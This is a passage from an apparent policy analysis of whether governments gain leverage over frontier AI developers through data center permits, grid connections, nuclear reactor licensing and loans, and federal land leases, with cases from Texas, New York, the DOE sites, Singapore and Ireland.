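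New York's Department of Public Service is using the state's moratorium on data centers to study electricity demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that the moratorium will end when officials finish the new standards.

The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, with a threshold of 20 MW. After issuing her order, Hochul still had until the end of 2026 to sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes, and in July her office had not ruled out signing, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). A statute would be harder for a governor to undo than an executive order. The bill's lower threshold would cover more ordinary data centers, but either threshold would cover a frontier training site, which is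 far larger.

New York had far fewer planned data centers to lose than Texas. The Pew Research Center counted 148 data centers in New York in February and six more in planning, while The Texas Tribune counted at least 248 planned in Texas. The two organizations may define a planned project differently, but that hardly explains a roughly fortyfold difference. The largest New York project in dispute is a 500 MW data center that Stream Data Centers wants to build in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester.

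Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. America's biggest technology companies were expected to spend that much on computing clusters about every five and a half days in 2026. A governor can refuse an investment that small without seriously damaging the state's economy, but the refusal also does little to restrain the companies. The $10 billion is also the value of planned projects, some of which might have failed without a moratorium.

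The terms New York is considering could still be demanding. Developers may have to pay into a local fund for needs such as childcare and lower energy bills, contribute to an insurance pool, and pay in advance for grid improvements. New York may also require them to finance new power plants that fit its clean-energy goals. Gas turbines that let a developer bypass the grid in Texas might not meet New York's terms.

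WXXI News reports that Hochul also announced an office to regulate advanced AI development. The office will begin to carry out the RAISE Act, a state law on AI transparency, and give developers a way to report critical safety incidents. Her government was therefore working on AI safety and data center permits at the same time, but separately. That makes sense because the state has six planned data centers, so a safety condition on permits would cover hardly any frontier training.

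### Towns, counties and other states

Local governments were refusing data centers before either governor acted. In June 2026, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a moratorium, and Oneonta, New York, has banned data center construction. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun's vote stands out because the county has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers and depends on them for much of its tax revenue. A pause on new applications does not affect the data centers already built there.

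Few proposed statewide bans on data centers have taken effect. Reason counted 15 states that were considering bans in July, but New York's moratorium was the only statewide one in force. Maine's legislature had passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

News stories described a freeze on 1,800 data center projects in Texas, but that was the number of requests in ERCOT's queue, according to National Law Review. The halt on energization applied to projects of 75 MW or more. ERCOT surveyed 247 data centers of that size, which is a more realistic upper limit on the number delayed. The true number is probably far lower, because few of those projects would have been ready for power before December.

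### What the measures ask about

| Measure | Legal form | What it asks about or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Statute | Site control, duplicate requests, payment for grid upgrades, emergency cut-off |
| Texas audit of August 2026 | Governor's letter | Subsidies, electricity use and on-site power, water and cooling, noise, light and traffic, ownership |
| New York moratorium | Executive order | Electricity demand, water, air quality, noise, effects on disadvantaged communities |
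| Hinojosa's proposed Texas law | Campaign promise | Electricity and water use, household bills, tax incentives, union labor, confidentiality agreements, residents' say in decisions |

None of these subjects is AI training, testing or security. The ownership question in Abbott's Texas directive comes closest, since a government has to know whose models a site runs before it can find out how they are tested, but the question covered only who owned and controlled each project. Two of the measures are orders that a governor drafted without a legislature, and Abbott chose the questions in his, so old statutes alone don't explain why AI models were left out.

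Both governors cited household bills, water and noise, which helps explain the absence. Residents can see a higher electricity bill or hear a turbine, but they probably do not know whether the nearest data center trains a frontier model or stores photographs.

### The November elections

Hinojosa became the first Democrat elected governor of Texas in more than three decades. In July she had called for a moratorium on data centers, and she made them a major theme in the last weeks of her campaign. Vikki Goodwin, another Democrat who promised to crack down on data centers, defeated Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT finalizes CEO contract that drew backlash from Lieutenant Gov. Dan Patrick* (2026). The lieutenant governor presides over the Texas Senate and strongly influences which bills it votes on. According to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los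 nuevos centros de datos* (2026), Democrats were likely to control the state House too.

Many voters were unhappy with data centers. A University of Houston poll in October found that 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limits on how many data centers companies can build. In a national exit poll, 76 percent opposed a new data center in their own community. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 42 percent of registered voters said limits on AI data centers were very important or their most important issue. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* reports all three polls.

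The last figure is the most relevant, because people can dislike data centers without voting on the issue. Even so, it is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. Texas Public Radio reports that affordability was a top concern, and high electricity bills would have hurt Abbott even if nobody had blamed data centers for them. Abbott had also halted approvals, so voters chose between two candidates who both promised restrictions.

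The election changed what a governor can safely refuse. Abbott began the year supporting the industry. Three months after stopping its grid connections, he lost, despite Elon Musk's backing, to an opponent who said he had not done enough. Other governors may conclude that approving data centers is riskier than delaying them, the opposite of what the theory of business's privileged position predicts.

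Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and may find a moratorium harder to impose than Abbott did. Infobae notes that a moratorium will depend on the legislature and the extent of her legal powers. Abbott's letters worked because the agencies followed them. Commissioners at both the utility and environmental agencies serve six-year terms, so she will start with his appointees. If they decide their statutes require them to process applications, she will need a new law.

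Her proposals are far stricter than Abbott's but address similar issues. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she wants data center companies to hire union labor and stop using nondisclosure agreements. Banning those agreements could help people find out which AI developers are building where. She has also said that companies should pay for the electric infrastructure they need and protect local water supplies. BAAJA, the new federal permitting law, strengthens her case on infrastructure because it lets states require data centers to bring new generation.

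### Whether a refused project moves or waits

Industry groups say that refusals send investment elsewhere. Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Meta and Google, warned that a 12-month pause would encourage its members to leave New York. The group has an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible for early-stage projects. For example, a developer that has invested only the $50 million ERCOT security in a one-gigawatt site in Texas would gain by forfeiting all of it if another state could connect the finished site three days sooner.

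A developer with a half-built campus has much more reason to wait out a halt. Suppose it has spent $6 billion on buildings and electrical equipment and can send the servers to another site. At the rate used earlier for buildings, the idle campus costs $65 million a month. If leaving meant losing only half of the $6 billion, the developer could wait almost four years before the idle buildings cost that much. The profit lost in the meantime makes the real limit shorter, but a halt of a few months is unlikely to drive the developer away.

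The projects that can be followed by name fit this pattern, though there are only a few:

- SpaceX waited out the permit halt and got its air permit for the same site at Starbase.
- Abilene apparently kept growing during the grid halt.
- OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico lost its gas pipeline and will probably open late, but it has not been reported as moving.
- xAI moved its power supply across a state line, from Memphis to Southaven, but kept the data center in Memphis.

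None of these is a clear case of a frontier campus moving to another state because it was refused. This is weaker evidence that refusals don't drive projects away than it seems, because the projects most likely to leave are the ones nobody hears about. A company that lets a land option expire in New York and buys land in Ohio has no reason to announce that the two decisions are connected.

Moving a project also gets harder as more states refuse data centers. About a quarter of the AI data center capacity planned in the United States is meant for Texas, according to CNN figures that Bickerton cites. Other states could easily absorb New York's six projects, but a long halt in Texas would force developers to queue in places where power plants and transformers are already scarce. Some would build off-grid or abroad instead.

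The developers that obtained air permits in November are in a stronger position than those still applying, because Hinojosa has promised to stop new approvals and revoking a permit would be legally harder than refusing a new one. Permit holders that also want to connect to ERCOT's grid will still have to request a connection after she takes office.

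## Nuclear restarts, new reactors and the public money behind them

A state can delay a gas plant by withholding air permits, but only the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a nuclear reactor. The federal government also lends money to nuclear plants and plans to provide land for new ones. Nuclear power is therefore a good test of whether a government's influence over AI developers comes from energy or from money. A rich developer can do without a federal loan, but it still needs a license to run a reactor.

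### What a restart involves

The owner of a closed reactor already has a building, a turbine and a design that regulators approved decades ago. In KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compares a restart to driving a car that has sat idle for a few years. The driver needs a valid license, and all the parts have to work. The owner must also rehire and retrain operators, buy fuel and persuade the NRC to restore the plant's permission to run.

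The builder of a new reactor has much more to do than a company restarting an old one. The NRC has to review the design and the site. Under the older of its two main procedures, the builder needs a permit to build the plant and a separate license to run it. The builder also has to order parts such as the reactor vessel, which few factories in the world can make.

A closed plant usually keeps its power lines but can lose its rights to use the grid. The Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, shut down in 2019. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (June 2026) reported that FERC had let Crane's owner, Constellation, transfer 760 MW of connection rights to it from a plant in Philadelphia. An owner without spare rights would probably have had to wait in PJM's queue.

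Owners are trying to restart three American nuclear plants. The last of the federal loans for these restarts closed in September, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

| | Palisades, Michigan | Crane, Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Year it closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
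| Buyer | Two rural cooperatives | Microsoft | Google, for most of the output |
| Federal loan | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Target | March 2027 (contract deadline) | 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Latest reported status | Fuel loaded, reactor in cold shutdown (30 November 2026) | Environmental review complete, license requests submitted (28 September 2026) | Loan closed, NRC approvals still needed (September 2026) |

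Palisades is the closest to running. Its owner, Holtec, bought it to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. By 30 November Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and bolted down the reactor's head, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). It still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the water, start a chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had toured the plant a month earlier and said it might restart by the end of November.

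The restart is more than a year behind Holtec's original plan, mostly because of physical problems. Inspections found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. Then one of the new fuel assemblies tipped 30 degrees after workers placed it in the reactor (Michigan Public, *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly*, 2026). Holtec could not retrieve the assembly with its usual machine, so it designed another method and had to get the NRC's approval before using it.

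The NRC approved the method in October but also warned Holtec about working conditions. According to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026), employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC said it had found no violations or significant safety problems, and the restart continued.

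The NRC has great power over Holtec, which cannot run the reactor without its permission. But the NRC has asked only about the reactor and the people who work there. Holtec's license expires in 2031, so the company will soon need the NRC's approval again to provide the 30 more years of service it has promised.

### Whether the plants needed the loans

The three loans total as much as $4.4 billion, a small sum for America's biggest technology companies. The borrowers are power companies, which have less money, but a 20-year contract with Microsoft should make it much easier for a power company to borrow from private lenders.

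The Crane restart probably did not need its federal loan. Constellation announced in 2024 that it would spend $1.6 billion on the project and sell the power to Microsoft, and the loan closed a year later. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation told KSL he could not think of a worse use of taxpayer money, because demand for the electricity is so strong that the projects carry little risk. But Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council thought the loans were a terrific way to get needed power.

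Such a loan may be worth little to the borrower. If the government charges 5 percent interest and a private lender would charge 7 percent, a $1 billion federal loan saves Constellation about $20 million a year. Crane would produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran 90 percent of the time, so the saving would be about $3 per megawatt-hour.

$20 million ÷ 6.6 million megawatt-hours ≈ $3 per megawatt-hour

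The Energy Department's loan to Constellation amounts to a small discount on electricity that Microsoft is already paying a premium for. If the department had demanded a promise about AI models in return, Constellation could have borrowed elsewhere.

The loan seems to have mattered much more at Palisades, the only one of the three plants without a technology company as its customer. The Biden administration approved the loan in 2024, and the Trump administration kept paying it out. Michigan added state funding because its officials wanted to keep the jobs and the energy. The cooperatives Wolverine Power and Hoosier Energy will take all of the plant's output, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). The government therefore has the most financial influence over Palisades, the plant least connected to AI.

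At Crane, a private customer also provided financial support that the state would not. Exelon, the former owner, closed the reactor after Pennsylvania's legislators refused to subsidize it. Five years later, Microsoft's contract made it worth reopening.

The restart of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant relies on both a private customer and public money. Google had already agreed to buy most of the plant's power when the Energy Department lent its owner, NextEra, up to $1.9 billion, but the loan was the last piece of financing the plant needed, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, called the project "a perfect example of data centers paying their own way." Google's payments may well cover the whole cost eventually, but taxpayers bear part of the risk until NextEra repays the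 loan.

### What Vogtle cost

Two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia are the usual benchmark for the cost of new American nuclear power. Their owners originally expected them to cost about $14 billion and start in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $35 billion, including financing. Together they produce about 2.2 GW, nearly the same as the three restarts.

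Vogtle: $35 billion ÷ 2.2 GW ≈ $16 billion per gigawatt

Crane: $1.6 billion ÷ 0.835 GW ≈ $1.9 billion per gigawatt

Even at Vogtle's price, a gigawatt of nuclear power costs less than half as much as a one-gigawatt AI site. A company like Google could afford that, but the reactors would take too long to build. Vogtle's builders took about eleven years from pouring the first reactor concrete to opening the second new unit, while developers build AI sites in two years or less.

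Vogtle also made companies wary of promising a price. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had taken on much of the risk of cost overruns there and at a similar project in South Carolina, and its losses drove it into bankruptcy in 2017. The South Carolina utilities abandoned their two reactors after spending about $9 billion. A technology company that signs a contract for electricity usually pays only for what the plant delivers, so somebody else has to pay if construction costs double. Few private companies want to take that risk, so governments have much more to offer new reactors than restarts.

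### Contracts for new reactors

AI companies have announced far more nuclear power than regulators have licensed for them. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo for up to 6.6 GW by 2035. Vistra already runs reactors, but TerraPower and Oklo were developing new designs, and Meta expected no electricity from them before 2030.

Amazon invested in the reactor designer X-energy in 2024 and plans to use up to 960 MW from its reactors in Washington State in the 2030s. But X-energy's first construction permit is for a plant that will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical works in Texas. The NRC (2026) announced it as the year's third permit for an advanced reactor, meaning one whose design differs from today's standard plants. The permit took 18 months and allows only construction (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*).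 Loading fuel or running the reactors requires another license.

Google's agreement with Kairos Power is further along in licensing but much smaller. The NRC approved construction of Kairos' Hermes 2 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in November 2024. In August 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority agreed to buy up to 50 MW from it, with Google's backing, starting in 2030. That would cover about 4 percent of the demand of a campus like Abilene's.

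Existing reactors can supply additional power sooner than new reactors can. Engineers can raise a reactor's output by replacing equipment such as its turbines and steam generators, a change called an uprate. On 6 October 2026 Google agreed to buy power for 20 years from uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, which will add 890 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 billion per gigawatt. The first uprate should be ready by 2028 and the last before the end of 2032.

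Google will also buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants under a separate 15-year agreement. These plants already supply the grid, so most of the power in the two deals is not new. *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to keep the plants economically viable. The companies also presented the deal as a response to PJM's "Bring Your Own Power" proposal and the White House's pledge on electricity bills. Pressure from PJM and the White House may therefore have affected what kind of power Google bought, though neither could force it to buy new nuclear capacity.

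The day before, the Energy Department had offered Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion to modernize three plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio and add 433 MW. Meta had said in January that it would support the same uprates. The two offers make a useful comparison. Google's contract supports twice as much new capacity with no federal loan in the reported terms, while Vistra may get public money for uprates that already had one of the world's richest companies behind them. (Vistra's project would also keep nearly 4 GW running for another 20 years, so its cost per new megawatt is misleading.)

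### Licenses, insurance, fuel and land

The NRC's power over a reactor is hard to avoid, but its legal purpose is narrow. The Atomic Energy Act bars the commission from licensing a plant that would be "inimical to the common defense and security." In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court read that phrase narrowly, although it sounds broad enough to cover dangerous AI. The court said Congress had in mind matters such as reserving enough nuclear material for the military and keeping the material and nuclear secrets away from disloyal people. Under that reading, the NRC would have trouble denying a reactor a license because of a model that the reactor's customer planned to train.

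The government is also trying to speed up its licensing. In October 2026, under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse data from reactors they have tested with the Energy Department or the military. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must still show that the commercial plant is safe and identify how it differs from the test reactor. Critics worried that classified data would weaken civilian oversight. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* notes that the NRC has been losing staff and that the White House's budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, said the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks." The NRC, like a state that promises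 fast approvals, will find it harder to use delay as a threat.

The federal government also supports nuclear power by limiting what a plant's owner can owe after an accident, a protection that money alone cannot easily replace. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners buy private insurance for roughly the first $500 million of damage, and the whole industry shares the cost above that, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything more. Without this limit, investors would be much less willing to finance reactors.

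Fuel also gives the government influence. Russia supplied nearly 26 percent of the enriched uranium that American reactors needed in 2025, according to WMUK. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but let the Energy Department grant waivers until the end of 2027, so some plants still need the department's permission to import it. Holtec says the fuel at Palisades contains no Russian uranium. Many advanced reactors need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which very few companies outside Russia and China make. The department has promised some of its own supply to several reactor companies, including Kairos and TerraPower. Those companies may depend on the government more for fuel than for money, though Google and Meta could buy electricity from other plants if the fuel never arrived.

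The government can also provide the site. In August 2026, the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies that will build and run very small reactors at military bases. The Commerce Department's plan for federal land is much larger and involves Westinghouse.

### A public share in Westinghouse

In October 2025 the Commerce Department announced a partnership with Westinghouse and its two owners, the uranium company Cameco and the investment firm Brookfield. The government would help finance and approve at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States. In return, it would receive a share of the company's profits.

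As announced, that share was 20 percent of whatever Westinghouse paid out to its owners above the first $17.5 billion. If the payments eventually reached $27.5 billion, the government would get:

20% × ($27.5 billion − $17.5 billion) = $2 billion

The government would get the right to this money only after committing to the $80 billion of reactors. It could also require Westinghouse to sell shares to the public by January 2029 if the company seemed likely to be worth at least $30 billion. The government's claim on the payments would then become a right to buy shares.

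The partnership has produced several announcements but no definitive agreements. In June 2026 the Energy Department made a separate conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion, by coincidence the same amount. The loan would fund parts that take a long time to make, for as many as ten of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors, the type at Vogtle (World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026)). On 31 July Westinghouse confidentially filed a draft for a public share sale (World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026)).

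On 30 September the United States and South Korea announced a $120 billion plan to build six AP1000 and two Korean APR1400 reactors on federal sites. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports that $100 billion is for construction and $20 billion is a contingency reserve. The reactors would total about 9.4 GW, so the plan would cost roughly $11 billion per gigawatt, or $13 billion if the builders use the whole reserve. Both figures are below Vogtle's $16 billion per gigawatt, but they leave out interest. To meet them, the builders would also need to avoid most of the problems that doubled Vogtle's cost.

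Brookfield Asset Management (2026) said the plan "commits up to $120 billion" of Korean investment, but described the terms as non-binding in the same announcement. Cameco listed what was still missing, including specific sites, financing, regulatory approvals and the final agreements for the October 2025 partnership. The two governments hope to transfer $10 billion by the end of 2026 for ordering parts early, and that transfer would be a clearer sign of progress.

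If the government gets a share of Westinghouse's profits, it will gain whenever somebody orders a Westinghouse reactor. Brookfield names AI as one source of demand for the new plants' electricity. A government that profits from this demand has a reason to want more data centers and may be less willing to refuse one. None of the published terms give it influence over how the reactors' customers train or test AI models.

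### The electricity behind enriched uranium

People who expect electricity to draw the government into AI sometimes point to the atomic bomb. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the rare isotope uranium-235, and the methods of the 1940s used enormous amounts of power. In September 1942 the US Army chose Oak Ridge for its enrichment plants partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority could supply electricity nearby. The Army also built its own large power station there, because even a brief outage could have disrupted enrichment.

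Enrichment needed even more power during the Cold War. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, built more plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio. By the mid-1950s the Commission was using about half of the Tennessee Valley Authority's electricity, and the utility had built large coal plants to meet the demand. Private utilities supplied the Portsmouth plant through a joint company, formed in 1952, which built two coal plants with a combined capacity of more than 2 GW, about enough for two of today's largest AI campuses.

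The government owned the bomb program before it needed this electricity. The availability of electricity helped determine where the enrichment plants were built, but the Army would have controlled them anywhere. Supplying the electricity gave the Tennessee Valley Authority no say over weapons. Its wartime chairman, David Lilienthal, later gained authority over them only because President Truman appointed him to lead the Atomic Energy Commission.

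If anything, the weapons program influenced the electricity industry more than the reverse. Its demand for power helped turn the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress had created to build dams, into a utility that relied mainly on coal. President Eisenhower's administration then tried to limit the utility's growth by having the Atomic Energy Commission contract with private companies for a power plant across the Mississippi from Memphis. The plan became a political scandal, and Eisenhower canceled it in 1955. The dispute was about whether public or private companies should supply electricity, not about how the commission made bombs.

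The precedent shows that a government can supply gigawatts quickly when it owns the program and is willing to pay, but not that a need for electricity brings a private technology under state control. The old enrichment sites may matter again, since they have land, transmission lines and a long history of nuclear work. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Oak Ridge and Paducah as two of four federal sites where it wanted private companies to build AI data centers and power plants.

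### The customer at the end of the contract

If the NRC withheld Crane's license, Constellation would lose its investment, but Microsoft would lose much less. Crane will send its power into PJM's grid, and Microsoft's data centers there can keep drawing from the grid whether or not Crane runs. A late restart would worsen PJM's shortage of generation for Microsoft and millions of other customers. Crane's 835 MW would fill about an eighth of the 6,600 MW gap in PJM's last auction.

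The loan terms also bind Constellation rather than Microsoft. The Energy Department could in principle lend only to plants whose customers had agreed to outside tests of their AI models, but Constellation would then have to get Microsoft to agree. If Microsoft refused, Constellation could look for a private loan at slightly higher interest. If the models belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft would need OpenAI's consent as well. A condition on the Duane Arnold loan would be easier to apply to Google, which trains its own frontier models, because only the plant's contract with Google would have to include it.

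The government would have more leverage if a data center got all its electricity from a single reactor and had no grid connection. Shutting the reactor would then stop the computers. But a reactor has to shut down for refueling every year or two, and Palisades shows how long an unexpected repair can take. A developer that wanted to run its servers all the time would need a grid connection or its own gas plant as backup, and either would reduce the effect of shutting the reactor.

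The government can influence developers most directly through federal land. A company that builds a data center on an Energy Department site has to sign a government lease, which could include security or testing terms that no utility commission could put in a tariff. A developer could refuse and build on private land, but few private sites will be next to a new reactor. The eight reactors in the Korean plan do not have sites yet, so the government can still decide who may build beside them and on what terms.

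## What governments have asked for in return for electricity

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to look for federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. In return, the companies would have to help the government test their AI models. President Trump revoked the order six months later. The order was probably the closest the United States has come to exchanging electricity for influence over AI.

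### What Biden's order asked for

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed each department to find at least three suitable sites if possible, preferably close to high-voltage lines with spare capacity. Agencies would try to finish the permits by the end of 2025 so that the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Applicants would have to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and how they would keep it secure, information that a utility commission normally has no reason to request.

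The order listed ten kinds of terms for the leases, to the extent that the law allowed them. Several covered familiar subjects. A company would pay all the costs, including a fair rent, and buy enough new clean power to match its consumption hour by hour. But four concerned the models or the people behind them:

- **Security:** The company would follow federal standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
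- **Testing:** Whoever owned or operated the data center would sign a memorandum with the government's AI Safety Institute to allow "collaborative research and evaluations on AI models."
- **Military and intelligence use:** The company would help the government assess the models regularly and, where appropriate, offer it access to them for national security work.
- **Investors:** The company would report who was financing the site and the models, and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security risk.

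The testing term covered any model that a company trained, changed, ran or stored at the site. A developer that trained a model in Texas and used the federal site only to serve it to users would still have agreed to evaluations of it. The government would therefore have learned about models that used little of the electricity it had helped to provide.

The testing term was fairly weak. A memorandum about evaluations does not require a model to pass them, and none of the ten terms let the government stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, so the order asked them for something they had already agreed to. Their acceptance would not have shown that a government could get a larger concession in return for electricity.

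### What Trump's order kept

Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025. The new order kept the plan to lease federal land and added offers of loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews. It contains no terms on testing models, protecting their weights or using clean power.

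One provision presumes that the government lacks substantial control over a project if federal aid covers less than half the cost. The presumption is used only to help decide whether the aid requires an environmental review, but it suits an administration that wants to support data centers without directing them.

The Energy Department announced its first four sites on 24 July, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order. Its leases there were therefore never subject to Biden's terms, and nobody found out whether a developer would have accepted them. The failure is better evidence of how easily a president can cancel a predecessor's order than of the government's bargaining power. A lease signed under Biden's order would have been much harder to change.

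Trump's order lets the departments offer "appropriate authorizations" for federal sites and does not forbid them from attaching testing conditions, so a future energy secretary could probably ask developers for tests without waiting for Congress.

### The federal sites

The Energy Department's first solicitations were for ordinary commercial leases. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms for Idaho National Laboratory. A company would get 6 to 18 months to plan, one or two years to build and at least ten years to operate. It would pay rent mainly in cash, get no federal money through the solicitation, and remove its equipment at the end. The department could bring up AI testing during its formal review before renewing the lease, but by then a frontier model from the site's first year would be long obsolete.

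Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers* notes that the government offered land at all four sites "as is, where is," so bidders had to consider possible ground contamination from decades of nuclear work.

By August 2026 the department had announced developers for these three sites. Portsmouth was not among the original four.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Last reported status |
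|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 GW | Government leasing land to an SB Energy affiliate; state permits pending in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 GW | Developers chosen in July; final documents not yet signed |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen in July to negotiate a lease |

The Savannah River project is the least certain. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) says that choosing Amentum for negotiations is not a final award. The plan is to run the site on gas until a nuclear plant can take over.

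The Paducah project is on federal land but still needs Kentucky's consent. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) says that the state's utility commission must approve the power contract. McCracken County's *PAEH Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the data center could open as early as 2028 but the gas plant no earlier than 2032. Until the gas plant opens, the campus would have to rely on the grid and its own batteries, which gives the commission a good reason to look closely at the contract. Brookfield describes the project as subject to negotiation.

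Portsmouth is by far the most important of the three. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) said SB Energy had promised to pay $4.2 billion for transmission, help fund the cleanup of the old uranium plant, give $40 million to nearby communities, and reduce its power use or supply backup power in emergencies. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says Japan will provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas plants there, as part of its trade deal with the United States.

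Five months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 GW of capacity at Portsmouth for 20 years, partly for "frontier training." The 8 GW covers only the computing equipment and is more than four times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

OpenAI promised $40 million more for local communities, $84 million in credits for Ohio students to use its coding tool, and annual reports on hiring, water and energy. Neither its announcement nor the department's mentions outside tests of models or protection of their weights. The lease could include such commitments in confidential terms, but the administration would have had little reason to hide a promise about AI safety.

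Local officials bargained over money. A term sheet dated 18 November and attributed to Pike County (2026) proposes $1.5 billion in payments in place of property tax over 15 years. This consists of $120 million early on and then about $5.4 million a year for each of 17 buildings. The term sheet also proposes $300 million in payments during construction and a sales tax guarantee worth $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion, for a total of $3.3 billion to $4.05 billion. Building 8 GW of computing would cost about $304 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt, so the county is asking for slightly more than 1 percent of that. The terms are still a draft, and the county wanted public comment before making a deal.

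Portsmouth is strong evidence that energy dependence does not naturally lead to control over conduct. The federal government owned part of the land and helped arrange the power, and OpenAI wants to train its best models there, yet the published terms concern money, electricity, cleanup and jobs. This may be partly because the department announced its partnership with SB Energy before OpenAI had publicly joined. To bind a later tenant to any testing terms, the department would have needed a clause requiring SB Energy to pass them on.

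The White House used its influence in a similar way outside federal land. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, according to w.media's *US government picks Savannah River Site for 1 GW AI data center*. Most of the main American frontier developers were therefore making promises about their data centers to the president at the same time, in response to his request that they protect household electricity bills.

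### Singapore, Ireland and China

Other countries have had less electricity to give out and have asked for more in return. Singapore, which has little land and imports almost all its fuel, stopped approving new data centers in 2019. When it resumed approvals, it made companies compete for capacity, and in 2023 it provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four applicants: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. It judged them on energy efficiency and on what they would contribute to the economy and to Singapore's international connections. A second competition, for at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025.

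Singapore got efficient buildings and could choose among investors, but a quarter of 80 MW would power only about 7,000 Blackwell chips, far too few for a frontier training run. Companies that wanted more power could build across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, and many did. Singapore could be demanding because it was willing to lose the largest projects, but this meant its demands did not apply to them.

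Ireland already had many data centers, which used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator to favor data centers that were outside crowded parts of the grid, could generate their own power or could cut consumption on request. New connections around Dublin nearly stopped. The regulator's December 2025 policy allows them again, but requires each new data center to provide generation or storage to match its full demand, and eventually to meet 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new Irish renewable power.

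These demanding terms concern energy. The Irish regulator has no duty to supervise AI, and most of the data centers it deals with run cloud services rather than frontier training. Its policy changes what a company has to build beside its servers, and American states can now do much the same under BAAJA.

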